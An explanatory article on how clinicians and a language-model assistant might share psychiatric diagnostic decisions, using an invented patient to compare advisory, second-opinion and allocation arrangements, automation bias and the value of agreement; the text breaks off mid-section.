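# Human–AI collaboration in psychiatric diagnosis: how clinicians and a language-model assistant should share the final decision

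## Psychiatric diagnosis and the ways a decision can be shared

Psychiatric diagnosis means identifying a mental disorder from a person's symptoms, behaviour and history. Clinicians use it to choose a treatment, estimate how an illness will develop and communicate with one another. *Computer-aided DSM-IV-diagnostics*, a 2005 study of an early software aid, observed that diagnosis rests mainly on the medical history, which laboratory tests and physical examinations seldom confirm. Language models, computer systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, can now read this history, propose diagnoses and discuss them with the clinician. How clinicians reach a diagnosis partly determines who should settle it when they and the model disagree.

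### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

Clinicians diagnose psychiatric disorders mainly by interview. In *Initial Psychiatric Assessment*, Michael First (2024) advises them to begin with open-ended questions about what brought the patient in and how far the symptoms interfere with daily life, then to ask about past episodes, earlier treatment, physical illness, medication and life events. A clinician who asks only about the presenting complaint can get the main diagnosis wrong. In First's example, nobody asks a patient with depression about past mania, a period of abnormally raised or irritable mood and high energy that seriously disrupts a person's life. The patient may then receive a diagnosis of major depressive disorder instead of bipolar disorder.

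The clinician also observes the patient during the interview. The mental status examination is a structured record of the patient's appearance, speech, emotional expression, thinking, perception and cognitive functions such as memory and orientation. It separates mood, which the patient reports, from affect, the emotional expression that the clinician sees. The two can differ, as when a patient denies feeling depressed but looks sad. Other signs that First lists include a tremor, the smell of alcohol and very rapid speech.

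Most of the evidence still comes from what the patient reports. *The epistemological role of empathy in psychopathological diagnosis*, a philosophical paper on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, points out that clinicians have to infer most mental symptoms from the patient's descriptions because they cannot observe them directly. Those descriptions are reliable only if the patient is willing to report sincerely, understands the questions and can recall the experience reasonably accurately.

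Relatives and old records can fill some of the gaps. The American Psychiatric Association's *Practice Guidelines for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults, Third Edition* describes family and friends as important sources on current behaviour and past history. A clinician normally needs the patient's consent to disclose anything to a relative, but may listen to one without it. The clinician also looks for medical causes (an overactive thyroid can produce anxiety, and corticosteroids can produce depression or mania) and asks about alcohol and drugs.

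From this material the clinician draws up a differential diagnosis, the list of disorders that could account for the symptoms, and then checks whether the patient meets the criteria for one of them. The criteria come from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. DSM-5-TR specifies symptom counts and durations. For example, a major depressive episode requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. ICD-11 describes the "essential features" of mood episodes and, according to *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11*, generally avoids symptom counts and duration cut-offs to leave room for clinical judgement.

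Even a DSM diagnosis involves more than counting symptoms, and the American Psychiatric Association declines to endorse a checklist approach to evaluation. It also rates the research supporting its evaluation guidelines as weak. When it wrote them, no prospective study had tested whether reviewing symptoms, trauma and treatment history makes diagnoses more accurate, so it based its recommendation to review them on expert consensus.

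### The case of Ms A

Ms A, an invented patient, is 24 and has had eight weeks of low mood. Her sister recalls a week last year in which Ms A slept little, talked fast and spent heavily. Ms A also drinks alcohol. The candidate diagnoses are major depression, bipolar II disorder and a substance-induced mood disorder.

Major depression fits if Ms A has enough other depressive symptoms and has never had a manic or hypomanic episode. Bipolar II disorder requires at least one major depressive episode, at least one episode of hypomania (which is milder than mania) and no history of mania. According to Johns Hopkins Guides' summary of DSM-5-TR, hypomania lasts at least four consecutive days and makes the person noticeably different from usual without causing significant impairment. An episode that involves significant impairment, hospital admission or psychosis is manic by definition.

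The sister's account does not quite meet these criteria. A week is long enough for hypomania or mania. Little sleep, fast speech and heavy spending could supply the three symptoms that DSM-5-TR requires, but she has not mentioned raised or irritable mood or increased energy, and without those the other symptoms do not make an episode. "Little sleep" is also ambiguous, because the criterion is a reduced need for sleep, which a person lying awake exhausted does not meet. The size of the spending matters because ruinous debts would point towards mania and therefore bipolar I disorder, which the clinician has to rule out before diagnosing bipolar II.

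Alcohol complicates both parts of Ms A's history. According to StatPearls' *Substance-Induced Mood Disorders* (2022), a substance-induced mood disorder looks like the corresponding independent one, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by timing. Substance-induced symptoms follow use of the substance and clear within about a month after severe intoxication or acute withdrawal ends. According to the Merck Manuals, the disorder also should not have appeared before the person used the substance. Withdrawal from alcohol can lower mood, while intoxication can cause euphoria and poor impulse control. The clinician therefore needs to know whether Ms A's low mood began before her heavier drinking, and whether she was drinking or taking a stimulant during the week her sister remembers.

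### Why the diagnosis is often provisional

One interview may not settle the diagnosis. The criteria for a depressive episode are the same in major depression and bipolar II disorder, so Ms A's current symptoms cannot show which she has. People with bipolar II disorder mostly seek help when depressed, and may remember a hypomanic week as a good one. *Pharmacotherapy for bipolar disorder and concordance with treatment guidelines* describes how clinicians miss hypomania when they do not ask the right questions or do not interview the family properly. They can then treat the illness as recurrent depression for years.

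Sometimes a patient has not yet had the episode that would settle the diagnosis. Depression usually comes before hypomania, and *Quetiapine monotherapy in bipolar II depression* cites a cohort in which 12.2% of patients had their diagnosis changed from major depression to bipolar II disorder over an average of 17.5 years. Some of the original diagnoses may have been correct given what anyone could have known at the time.

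A patient's response to treatment is also evidence about the diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association advises clinicians to reconsider a diagnosis if the usual treatments fail, or if hypomania appears during treatment for depression. Authors disagree about how much such hypomania proves. *An Integrated Treatment Approach for Bipolar II Disorder*, a 2025 case study, describes a woman whose doctors treated her for depression for five years until an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, brought on hypomanic symptoms. The case study calls her course of illness "pathognomonic", meaning sufficient by itself to establish bipolar II disorder. *Revisiting the prevalence of bipolar disorder* (2026) argues that a rise in mood on antidepressants is not a diagnostic marker on its own, and that clinicians should also consider its timing, whether it persists after a change of medication, and the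 family history. The more cautious view seems better, because a single case cannot show how often the sign is misleading.

### Why the choice changes treatment

For major depression, clinicians usually offer an antidepressant, psychotherapy or both. For depression in bipolar II disorder, guidelines commonly recommend starting with quetiapine, an antipsychotic, and advise caution about prescribing an antidepressant alone. *Systematic Review of Second-Generation Antidepressant Monotherapy for Acute Bipolar-II Depression* (2025) reports that, in practice, half of patients with bipolar II disorder receive antidepressants, although experts do not commonly recommend them.

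The danger of a wrong choice here is disputed. Clinicians have traditionally worried that an antidepressant will trigger mania. The Psychopharmacology Institute, a teaching site, discusses a network meta-analysis (a pooled comparison of many trials) in which no antidepressant carried a significantly higher risk of mania than placebo. That does not prove the risk is zero, and the site presents the result as a challenge to standard advice on bipolar I disorder, not bipolar II. For Ms A, a diagnosis of bipolar II disorder would still change which drug her clinician considers first and which warning signs she and her sister learn to watch for.

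If alcohol is causing the depression, the order of treatment changes. NICE, which advises the health service in England, tells clinicians in *Alcohol use disorders* to treat the alcohol misuse first and to assess the depression if it continues after three to four weeks of abstinence. The UK government's alcohol treatment guidance, in *18. People with co-occurring mental health conditions*, also starts with the drinking when the depression is not severe. But it says there is no evidence that delaying mental health treatment for weeks or months to monitor abstinence helps people. A few sober weeks may clarify Ms A's diagnosis without justifying a delay in her care. Substance-induced depression can also be dangerous. StatPearls cites one study that estimated an almost fourfold increase in the risk of suicide attempts when a mood disorder arises in the context of substance use.

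### Prediction models and assistants

Two kinds of system could take part in Ms A's diagnosis, separately or together. A prediction model takes in data about a patient and outputs a label or a probability. Given Ms A's age, prescriptions and family history, it might return a 30% probability of bipolar disorder. It does not converse, and the meaning of its output depends on what its developers trained it to predict, which might be a diagnosis in the record next year or a questionnaire score today.

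An assistant is a system built on a language model that reads clinical text, proposes or questions diagnoses and converses with the clinician. It could read the notes on Ms A, list candidate diagnoses and answer when the clinician asks what counts against bipolar II disorder. It can handle a much wider range of tasks than a prediction model, but its performance is harder to measure because its answers can change with the wording of the question and with what the clinician chose to write down. An assistant that reads only text has no information about Ms A's expression or the smell of alcohol on her breath unless someone has recorded them.

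Developers can also place an assistant in front of a prediction model. The prediction model produces the 30%, and the assistant explains the figure and answers questions about it. The probability may be wrong, or the assistant may give a fluent reason for it (say, the sister's account) that played no part in the calculation. Evidence that the prediction model is accurate therefore does not establish that the explanations are, and a convincing explanation is little evidence that the probability is accurate.

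### What the final decision contains

The final decision is the diagnosis that the clinician or service records and acts on, including how certain it is. It can also be a choice to wait. The decision has several parts, and a clinician and an assistant can agree on one but disagree on another.

Someone must first decide how much weight to give the sister's memory of a week a year ago, and whether Ms A's own account of her drinking is complete. A chatbot may also have influenced how Ms A describes her symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that patients consult chatbots about their mental health and rarely tell their clinicians. It cites a survey of 1,200 psychologists in which 30% reported that patients had used AI to diagnose themselves before seeking help. If Ms A has already gone over her symptoms with a chatbot, its framing may reach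 the clinician's notes, and an assistant that reads those notes may wrongly treat it as independent evidence.

The next step is to list the diagnoses under consideration. An omission here is serious because nobody chooses a diagnosis that isn't on the list. A clinician who considers only major depression and alcohol has excluded bipolar II disorder without ever judging it. Choosing among the candidates is a separate step, and the one that most resembles an exam question with a single right answer.

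The remaining parts are certainty and timing. "Major depression, provisional" and "major depression, established" share a name but lead to different care, because the next clinician who reads a provisional diagnosis knows to keep asking about hypomania. The clinician may also put off the choice until Ms A has had some weeks without alcohol, or until her sister can come in. Waiting is a decision with its own risks and benefits. A clinician who rightly waited would get no credit on a test that scores only the name of the top diagnosis.

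### Three arrangements

In the advisory arrangement, the clinician decides every case and the assistant supplies evidence or suggestions. In the second-opinion arrangement, the clinician and the assistant each judge the case before seeing the other's view, and the clinician or service then compares the two judgments. In the allocation arrangement, each case, or part of a case, goes to whichever of the two is likely to judge it more reliably.

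Under the advisory arrangement, the assistant might point out that nobody has asked Ms A about her energy during the week of heavy spending, and leave the rest to her clinician. Under the second-opinion arrangement, her clinician would record "major depression, provisional" before opening the assistant's answer. If that answer was bipolar II disorder, the disagreement would be a reason to call the sister. An allocation rule might have the assistant list candidate diagnoses and reserve for the clinician any case in which alcohol obscures the history.

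These arrangements depend on different conditions. Allocation requires a way to tell in advance whether the clinician or the assistant is more reliable for a given kind of patient, which is hard to establish because psychiatrists often disagree about the correct diagnosis. A second opinion is most useful when the clinician and the assistant make different mistakes, and it requires a sound way to resolve their disagreements. The advisory arrangement relies on the clinician to notice when the advice is wrong.

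Clinicians can fail at that through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to fail to act when there is none, despite contrary evidence they have or could have checked. The psychologist Llewellyn van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. Ms A's clinician would make an error of commission if they heard the sister's story and still accepted an assistant's suggestion of major depression that didn't take it into account. They would make an error of omission if they didn't check Ms A's thyroid because the assistant hadn't mentioned it. The opposite failing is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice, for instance because it came from a machine.

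Trust calibration means that a clinician relies on advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. It differs from model calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct in about seven of every ten cases to which it assigns 70% confidence, but a clinician may follow it in the other three as well. Supporters of the arrangements also disagree about whether explanations or conversation improve trust calibration, since both could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

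The arrangements also differ in who is responsible for the result. *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications* (2026) quotes a passage from the ICD-11 manual that makes "the diagnosing health professional" responsible for a formulation that suits the individual patient. That fits the advisory arrangement easily, but it is much less clear whom the phrase would cover if a service had assigned Ms A's diagnosis to the assistant.

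## The case for the clinician deciding and the assistant advising

Psychiatric associations in the United States favour keeping decisions with the clinician, as the advisory arrangement does. This arrangement would also change current practice least, because clinicians already read questionnaires, letters and colleagues' opinions before they make a diagnosis.

### What its supporters propose

*The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (Ruan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a "subordinate partner" to the clinician. In this framework, the clinician keeps authority over every clinical decision and is responsible for it. The AI analyses data and looks for patterns, while the clinician does the work that needs empathy or ethical judgement. The clinician must be able to examine the AI's reasoning, and the patient must consent to the use of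 AI.

The paper describes how a system could help a clinician treat a patient with depression. Before the appointment, the system would read the health record, laboratory results and intake questionnaires, compare them with the clinical literature, and write a short brief on possible additional disorders, risk factors and treatments. The clinician would read the brief and could then spend the whole session building rapport and exploring the patient's experience. The paper is a perspective piece and contains no new data.

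The psychiatrist Christoph Correll divides the work in a similar way. In an interview, *AI and the Future of Psychiatry* (Correll, 2026), he calls the aim "task replacing, not people replacing". He most wants to hand over routine history-taking. Patients would talk to an avatar at home about past admissions and medication, correct the resulting summary, and send it to the clinician. The program would flag inconsistent answers, which might mean that the patient's thinking is too disordered for a self-report and that the clinician needs to do the full interview. A second program, linked to the health record, would suggest a diagnosis and two or three treatments, which the clinician could accept or reject. If it lacked information, it would have to ask questions before making a recommendation, such as whether the patient had liver problems or had ever been suicidal or manic.

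Correll has a commercial interest in this model. He is chief medical officer of MedLink Global, which is developing such a system, according to the summary of the conversation in *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (2026). He reports that in work with the Mayo Clinic on about 40,000 patients, outcomes were better where clinicians had made the choices the system now suggests. This is weak support for the system as an adviser, because none of those clinicians had its advice, the choices he describes concern treatment rather than diagnosis, and the clinicians who made them may have been more skilled or had patients who were easier to treat. The same summary cites a 2025 review of 84 decision-support products for mental health care. Only seven had regulatory clearance in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom, and the reviewers found five peer-reviewed validation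 studies for those seven.

The American Psychiatric Association adopted its *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice and Research* in March 2024. "Augmented intelligence" is the Association's preferred term for AI that supports human judgement. *Artificial Intelligence at APA and on the Hill*, an article in the Association's newspaper, reports that its experts stress the clinician's role and the importance of "not ceding clinical decision-making to AI". The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026) calls for regulation to ensure that automated systems do not override clinical judgement.

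Some of the reasons for these positions are likely to last longer than others. The American Psychiatric Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* page cites the limits of current AI, the variety within psychiatric illnesses and the incomplete understanding of their biology. Better models could remove the limits of current AI. The other two problems would remain, but they make diagnosis harder for clinicians too.

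South Korean psychiatrists take much the same view as the American associations. For *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) sent three open-ended questions to all members of the Korean Neuropsychiatric Association in late 2025. Of 408 respondents, 311 gave at least one usable answer. Some already used chatbots to summarise records, compare medications or draft educational material, and they were comfortable with structured tasks whose results they could check. They were much less comfortable with a chatbot acting as a therapist, diagnostic authority or crisis responder. The researchers summarise the general view as "useful as an adjunct, not acceptable as a replacement". One question asked respondents to compare AI with "human therapists", so many of the answers concern therapy more than diagnosis.

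Opinion in North America is more divided on whether AI assistance is worthwhile. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026) reports that 40% of members surveyed in 2026 thought AI-assisted treatment was riskier than traditional methods, while 38% thought it would make professionals more effective.

These surveys and policies are good evidence of what psychiatrists would accept, but not of which arrangement produces better diagnoses. None of them compared diagnoses made with and without an assistant, and psychiatrists have a professional interest in keeping the decision.

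### Why the clinician should have the last word

The argument for the clinician making the final decision is that the clinician sees what the text leaves out, can gather more information, has a relationship with the patient, and has to answer for the result.

A clinician can notice symptoms that a patient doesn't report. One respondent to Kim and colleagues described a patient who was angry because ChatGPT had given a different diagnosis from the attending psychiatrist. The respondent wrote that the psychiatrist was right, and that ChatGPT had erred because the patient had mentioned only the symptoms they acknowledged. Nobody checked the conversation independently, and the respondent was also a psychiatrist. But the explanation is plausible, and the same problem would affect any system that has only the patient's account.

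An assistant that reads a clinician's notes is better informed than that chatbot, and lacks only what nobody wrote down. The clinician still has more evidence than the assistant, but may misjudge it. For example, a clinician who sees Ms A looking flat and slow may attribute this to depression when the cause is heavy drinking the night before.

The clinician's ability to ask another question is a weaker argument for letting them decide than it used to be, because Correll's proposed system also asks for missing facts, and other researchers are training models to conduct the interview itself. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that practised on simulated psychiatric patients and was rewarded for accurate diagnosis, good communication and safety together. Its introduction explains that this is difficult because illness can distort how patients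 tell their history, and patients often do not realise that a failed treatment or a physical illness is relevant.

Clinicians are also short of time. One Korean clinician told the designers of an interview system that an hour or two would be enough to gather everything, but that clinicians never get that long. An assistant that has already interviewed the patient may have asked more questions than the clinician can in a 30-minute appointment. The clinician can still gather information beyond the conversation. Ms A's clinician can telephone her sister, order a thyroid test, examine Ms A for signs of alcohol withdrawal and see her again in three weeks. An assistant can recommend these steps, but someone has to carry them out and judge whether the sister is a reliable witness.

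**Having a relationship with the patient.** Ruan and colleagues point out that the quality of the relationship between therapist and patient is the most robust predictor of how well therapy works. That finding is about treatment, but the relationship also matters in diagnosis because a patient who trusts the clinician may disclose more and is more likely to come back. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* analyses 354 free-text comments from mental health professionals in several countries. One of the most prominent themes was the claim that AI cannot replicate the therapeutic relationship.

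Some patients, however, may disclose more to a machine. A respondent told Kim and colleagues about a patient who had rarely confided in anyone but spoke more openly in treatment after using a chatbot. Even if patients do disclose more to clinicians, this is a reason for a clinician to conduct the interview and explain the result, not evidence that the clinician is the better judge of what the answers mean. Patients already accept diagnoses that depend on a pathologist they never meet.

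**Answering for the result.** A patient can complain about a clinician, and a regulator can investigate one. This reason for letting the clinician decide would hold even if models became more accurate than clinicians, but it requires the clinician to have real control. If Ms A's clinician cannot tell why the assistant favours major depression, or has no time to find out, making the clinician responsible gives Ms A someone to blame but does not protect her. Ruan and colleagues accept this, and argue that a recommendation is not clinically valid if a clinician cannot understand and defend it.

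Together, the premises make a strong case for keeping a clinician involved in every diagnosis, but a weaker one for having the clinician make the final choice. The weaker case depends on how well clinicians use the extra information they have and whether they actually control the decision.

### Evidence without a verdict

In a stricter version of the advisory arrangement, the assistant gathers and orders the evidence but does not suggest a diagnosis. This is meant to protect the clinician's control over the decision, because the clinician draws the conclusion without a suggestion to defer to.

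Researchers at KAIST and Gangnam Severance Hospital in South Korea have built a system that comes close to this. Jung, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Flexible Psychiatric History-Taking and Visualization*, first interviewed six psychiatrists and clinical psychologists. In the clinics they described, a trainee often takes the history before a senior psychiatrist makes the diagnosis. The clinicians thought an AI interviewer could help with the trainee's part. One wanted it to ask the questions, record the answers and write a summary, leaving the diagnosis to the clinician.

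The interviewer is a text chatbot. Its knowledge base contains the DSM-5 criteria for major depression, generalised anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and insomnia. It also covers six areas of daily functioning, such as self-care and getting along with other people. The conversation repeats four steps:

1. **Ask.** The chatbot opens with a question such as "What brings you here today?" and later takes its questions from a plan that it keeps revising.
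2. **Evaluate.** It judges whether the answer is relevant, clear, informative and detailed enough. If not, it asks up to two follow-up questions.
3. **Check.** It ends the interview when time runs out, or earlier if it has enough information to account for the disorders it is considering.
4. **Plan.** It updates its list of possible disorders, works out which symptoms and areas of functioning it has not covered, and puts the most important one next.

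In the researchers' example, a patient reports low mood and loss of pleasure, then trouble concentrating and sleeping. The chatbot first considers depression, adds anxiety after hearing about the sleep problems, and then asks about excessive worry. It also reflects the patient's feelings and restates long answers, because the six clinicians said patients reveal more when they feel heard.

The clinician then opens a dashboard with the transcript on the left and, on the right, a summary of the patient's main complaints, symptoms, difficulties in daily life and "potential disorders". Clicking on an item highlights the patient's words in the transcript. A separate box lists subjects the chatbot did not cover. The system therefore still makes some diagnostic suggestions. The clinicians had asked for candidate diagnoses to guide their questions, but a clinician who reads the list first may begin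 with those diagnoses in mind.

Jung and colleagues tested the interviewer on 1,440 virtual patients generated with language models. They created 30 patients aged 19 to 33 for each combination of eight conditions (the five disorders and three pairs of them) and six conversation styles, such as "verbose", "upset" and "reserved". They measured completeness, the share of essential items the chatbot had collected at a given time.

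With patients who spoke plainly, completeness passed 90% within 10 minutes for depression, generalised anxiety and insomnia. After 30 minutes, it was 98% for PTSD but only 83% for ADHD and 78% for ADHD combined with depression. The researchers traced the poor ADHD results to how the virtual patients described their lives. A patient who missed deadlines would also mention feeling guilty, stressed or lonely, and the chatbot would follow up on depression or anxiety instead.

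This result is a problem for the stricter version. The chatbot had not given anyone a diagnosis, yet its early guess determined which questions it asked and therefore what the clinician could read. A clinician can more easily reject a suggested diagnosis than notice that a question was never asked. The box of uncovered subjects helps only if the chatbot has recognised that a missing subject is important.

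Nineteen clinicians, with an average of almost 12 years' experience, then each reviewed five of the conversations and their dashboards. On a five-point scale, they gave the interviews 3.96 for structure, 3.84 for technique and 3.69 for the information collected for diagnosis. Some compared the chatbot to a first-year trainee. Eleven praised it for covering the essentials in an organised way, and one admitted missing many of the depression criteria as a first-year trainee. Five thought it was poor at picking up emotional nuance or drawing out personal history.

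They disagreed about the purpose of a first interview. Ten wanted the chatbot to cover many subjects, while nine wanted it to explore fewer in more depth. They also disagreed about whether it should ask about suicide and trauma. Some argued that nobody can assess depression properly without asking about suicidal thoughts, and that some patients might answer a machine more readily. Others feared that patients could react in ways the chatbot could not handle. Jung and colleagues suggest that the chatbot should establish only whether such a problem exists and leave the details to a clinician, who would be close by in a hospital.

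The study shows that clinicians find the design plausible and that the chatbot can fill in most of a prepared list. It does not show that the dashboard improves diagnosis, because a complete list can still be inaccurate, no real patient took part, and the clinicians read finished conversations outside their normal work. Jung and colleagues expect completeness to be lower with real patients, who are less predictable.

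### What the assistant would do for Ms A

The five-disorder version of the KAIST system could mislead Ms A's clinician. She would report eight weeks of low mood, and the chatbot would work through the criteria for depression. Once it had enough evidence for depression, it could end the interview without asking about the week her sister remembers, and the dashboard would still look complete. Jung and colleagues report good results in additional simulations of bipolar disorder, so a version with those criteria might ask about past periods of unusual energy. They did not test substance use disorders, and Ms A's drinking is central to her case.

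A better assistant for Ms A would put her drinking and her moods on one timeline, with each entry linked to her own words or her sister's. It would flag that nobody has established whether she needed less sleep that week or could not sleep, but it would not rank the three possible diagnoses. Her clinician would call the sister, ask Ms A about the spending, and decide whether to record a provisional diagnosis or wait.

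Correll's rule about missing information would also help, since his system would require a history of mania, among other facts, before recommending a treatment. But Ms A might sincerely answer that she has never been manic, because she remembers the week as a good one. The system could then recommend a treatment, and her clinician would need to know that the answer came from Ms A alone.

### Whether the clinician stays in control

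The main objection to the advisory arrangement is that a clinician who almost always accepts the assistant's suggestions has only nominal control. A good assistant will usually be right, so frequent agreement is not itself a fault. But the clinician's control matters when the assistant is wrong, and experiments with deliberately wrong advice show that doctors often follow it.

The promise of saving time makes this worse. A clinician can spend the time an assistant saves on talking to the patient or on checking the assistant's work, but not both. Ruan and colleagues recognise that checking could become a burden and ask for software that makes it easy. The links in the KAIST dashboard, for example, let a clinician confirm in seconds that the summary matches what Ms A said, but finding out what she was never asked takes much longer.

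Clinician control can also have a drawback when the clinician does use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial with 50 doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 on written cases had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used six vignettes from general medicine and did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but it suggests that good advice can be wasted when a clinician has the final say.

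Clinicians who rely on an assistant may also lose the skill they need to overrule it. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

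The study was retrospective and had no randomised comparison group. The patients whom doctors examined without the software may have differed before and after its introduction, and the season or some other change at the centres could have affected the results. Three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Sánchez calls the finding an early signal, which seems right.

The study's implications for psychiatry are even less clear. The software marked spots on a video image, whereas an assistant in psychiatry would take a history or suggest a diagnosis in words, and the skills involved may not decline in the same way. A decline would probably be harder to detect in psychiatry. Endoscopists can count the adenomas they find, and a laboratory can confirm them, but psychiatrists have no comparable count and may not learn for years that a patient they treated for depression has bipolar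 disorder.

Trainees could be at greater risk than the experienced doctors in Poland, because they might never acquire the skill. The KAIST system would take over the first interview, where trainees in the clinics that Jung and colleagues describe practise taking a history. A senior psychiatrist who notices that the chatbot has overlooked ADHD probably learned to do that in interviews like these. No study has tested whether trainees who use such a system become worse interviewers.

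Supporters of the advisory arrangement can reply that one observational study of bowel examinations is weak grounds for rejecting it. Clinicians also forget to ask important questions when they work without an assistant, and one that reminds them may also teach them. Ruan and colleagues want professional courses to train clinicians to verify AI output. Such training may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned worse when given wrong suggestions.

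A more convincing reply is to preserve the skill deliberately. Trainees could conduct some first interviews themselves before reading the assistant's version, and experienced clinicians could occasionally do the same. Sánchez proposes that services monitor how often clinicians overrule the system and test how well they perform without it, though nobody has yet shown that these measures protect patients. The rate of overruling is ambiguous on its own, because a clinician who never disagrees may have an excellent assistant or may have stopped thinking about its answers. To tell which, a service would need to ask the clinician for a written diagnosis before they see the assistant's work.

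## The case for two independent opinions

In the second-opinion arrangement, the clinician and the assistant judge each case separately. Supporters expect the two to be wrong about different patients, so that disagreement will show which cases need another look. In the advisory arrangement, the clinician reads the assistant's suggestion before deciding, so agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

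### Sending disagreements to another clinician

Doctors already use second opinions. A patient or physician may ask for one, or a rule may require it, as Kempt and Nagel (2021) note in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. In German breast cancer screening, for example, a second expert automatically checks the first physician's diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel consider whether a diagnostic system could take the second expert's place.

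Kempt and Nagel begin with a disagreement between two physicians. Because they are equally qualified, each should become less confident. They can then compare their reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence. Kempt and Nagel argue that a machine cannot take part in this exchange, because its answer comes from statistical associations in its training data and no reason the physician offers will change it. The physician must then either dismiss the machine's answer, which would defeat the purpose of asking for it, or adopt it and take responsibility for a conclusion they cannot explain.

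They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". If the system contradicts the physician's diagnosis, the physician must consult another physician. If the system agrees, the physician doesn't need to do anything more. The system would replace many human second opinions, but a human would still be responsible for every diagnosis.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an imagined case. A physician consults a colleague with an excellent record, who disagrees and then dies before the two can discuss it. They argue that the physician should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This is convincing if the colleague left only the name of a disorder. But if the colleague had also written that nobody had asked the sister about the patient's energy, the physician could check that without the colleague's help.

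Kempt and Nagel wrote before clinicians had assistants that could discuss a case in ordinary language and revise their answers in response. A language-model assistant can give written reasons for its answer, as a colleague might in a note. Those reasons may not be what produced the answer, but a clinician can still check whether they are true of the patient. Supplying a missing fact can therefore settle some disagreements without a third opinion.

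The rule also depends on the physician deciding first. Kempt and Nagel warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a short summary of their paper, that physicians may consult the machine first and fit their diagnosis to its answer. They suggest building systems that only respond to a physician's diagnosis, or relying on professional ethics. Software that withholds its answer until the physician has decided seems safer, since a clinician who is running late has a reason to look early.

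In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object to the part of the rule that lets agreements stand. Two judges can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, so a physician who treats the machine's answer as confirmation should be able to explain why it is. Ms A's clinician might choose major depression after hearing the sister's story and finding it too vague, while the assistant might choose it because the notes do not mention the sister. Their agreement would then hide a gap in the assistant's evidence.

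Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule, applied consistently, would require another physician after an agreement as well as after a disagreement. Diagnosis would then take longer than without the machine, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule. How much checking agreements need depends on how often two judges who agree are both wrong.

### What an agreement is worth

Suppose a clinician and an assistant each choose between two diagnoses for 1,000 patients, and one of the two diagnoses is correct for each patient. The clinician is right for 700 patients (70%) and the assistant for 750 (75%). Their errors are independent if the assistant is wrong equally often whether the clinician is right or wrong. Then both are right for 525 patients (0.70 × 0.75 × 1,000) and both are wrong for 75 (0.30 × 0.25 × 1,000). They agree on 600 patients, and the diagnosis they agree on is correct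 for 525 of them, or 87.5%.

Now suppose the clinician and the assistant are both wrong about 150 patients, while each remains as accurate as before. The clinician alone is wrong about another 150 and the assistant alone about another 100, which leaves 600 patients they are both right about. They now agree on 750 patients and are right about 80% of them.

| Per 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Both wrong about 150 |
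|---|---|---|
| Both right | 525 | 600 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 150 |
| Only the clinician right | 175 | 100 |
| Only the assistant right | 225 | 150 |
| Share right when they agree | 87.5% | 80% |
| Assistant right when they disagree | 56.25% | 60% |
| Clinician right when they disagree | 43.75% | 40% |

When clinicians and the assistant make the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is a less reliable sign that the diagnosis is correct. A service that looked only at how often they agreed would mistake these shared errors for better performance.

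When the clinician and the assistant disagree, the assistant is right slightly more often. But if the service always sided with the assistant, it would diagnose 750 patients correctly, the same number as if it had never asked the clinician. Comparing opinions improves accuracy only if someone can settle the disagreements better than by always choosing the assistant's answer. If another psychiatrist settled them and was right 70% of the time, the service would diagnose 805 patients correctly if the clinician's and assistant's errors were independent, and 775 if they shared errors. The real gain would probably be smaller, because cases on which two judges disagree are likely to be harder than average.

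These figures partly support Jongsma and Sand. If the clinician and the assistant share errors, the service would still be wrong about 225 patients after the other psychiatrist had settled every disagreement. The clinician and the assistant would have agreed about 150 of them, so the rule would never have sent those patients to the other psychiatrist. But this does not mean every agreement needs another physician. A service could have psychiatrists reassess a random sample of agreements, which would show roughly how many are wrong and for which kinds of patient.

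Ms A has three candidate diagnoses, so the clinician and the assistant can disagree and both be wrong. Their agreement can also be stronger evidence than it would be with only two candidates. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the two wrong diagnoses, they are right in about 93% of the cases where they agree. In practice, they may well make the same error. If neither knew about the week of heavy spending, both would probably choose major depression.

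### How people and models come to share errors

A clinician and an assistant can make the same mistake because they read the same incomplete notes or give the same misleading detail too much weight. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, 2025) tested for one such mistake, trauma-related diagnostic overshadowing, in which a traumatic event in the patient's history leads a clinician to diagnose PTSD although the symptoms point to another disorder.

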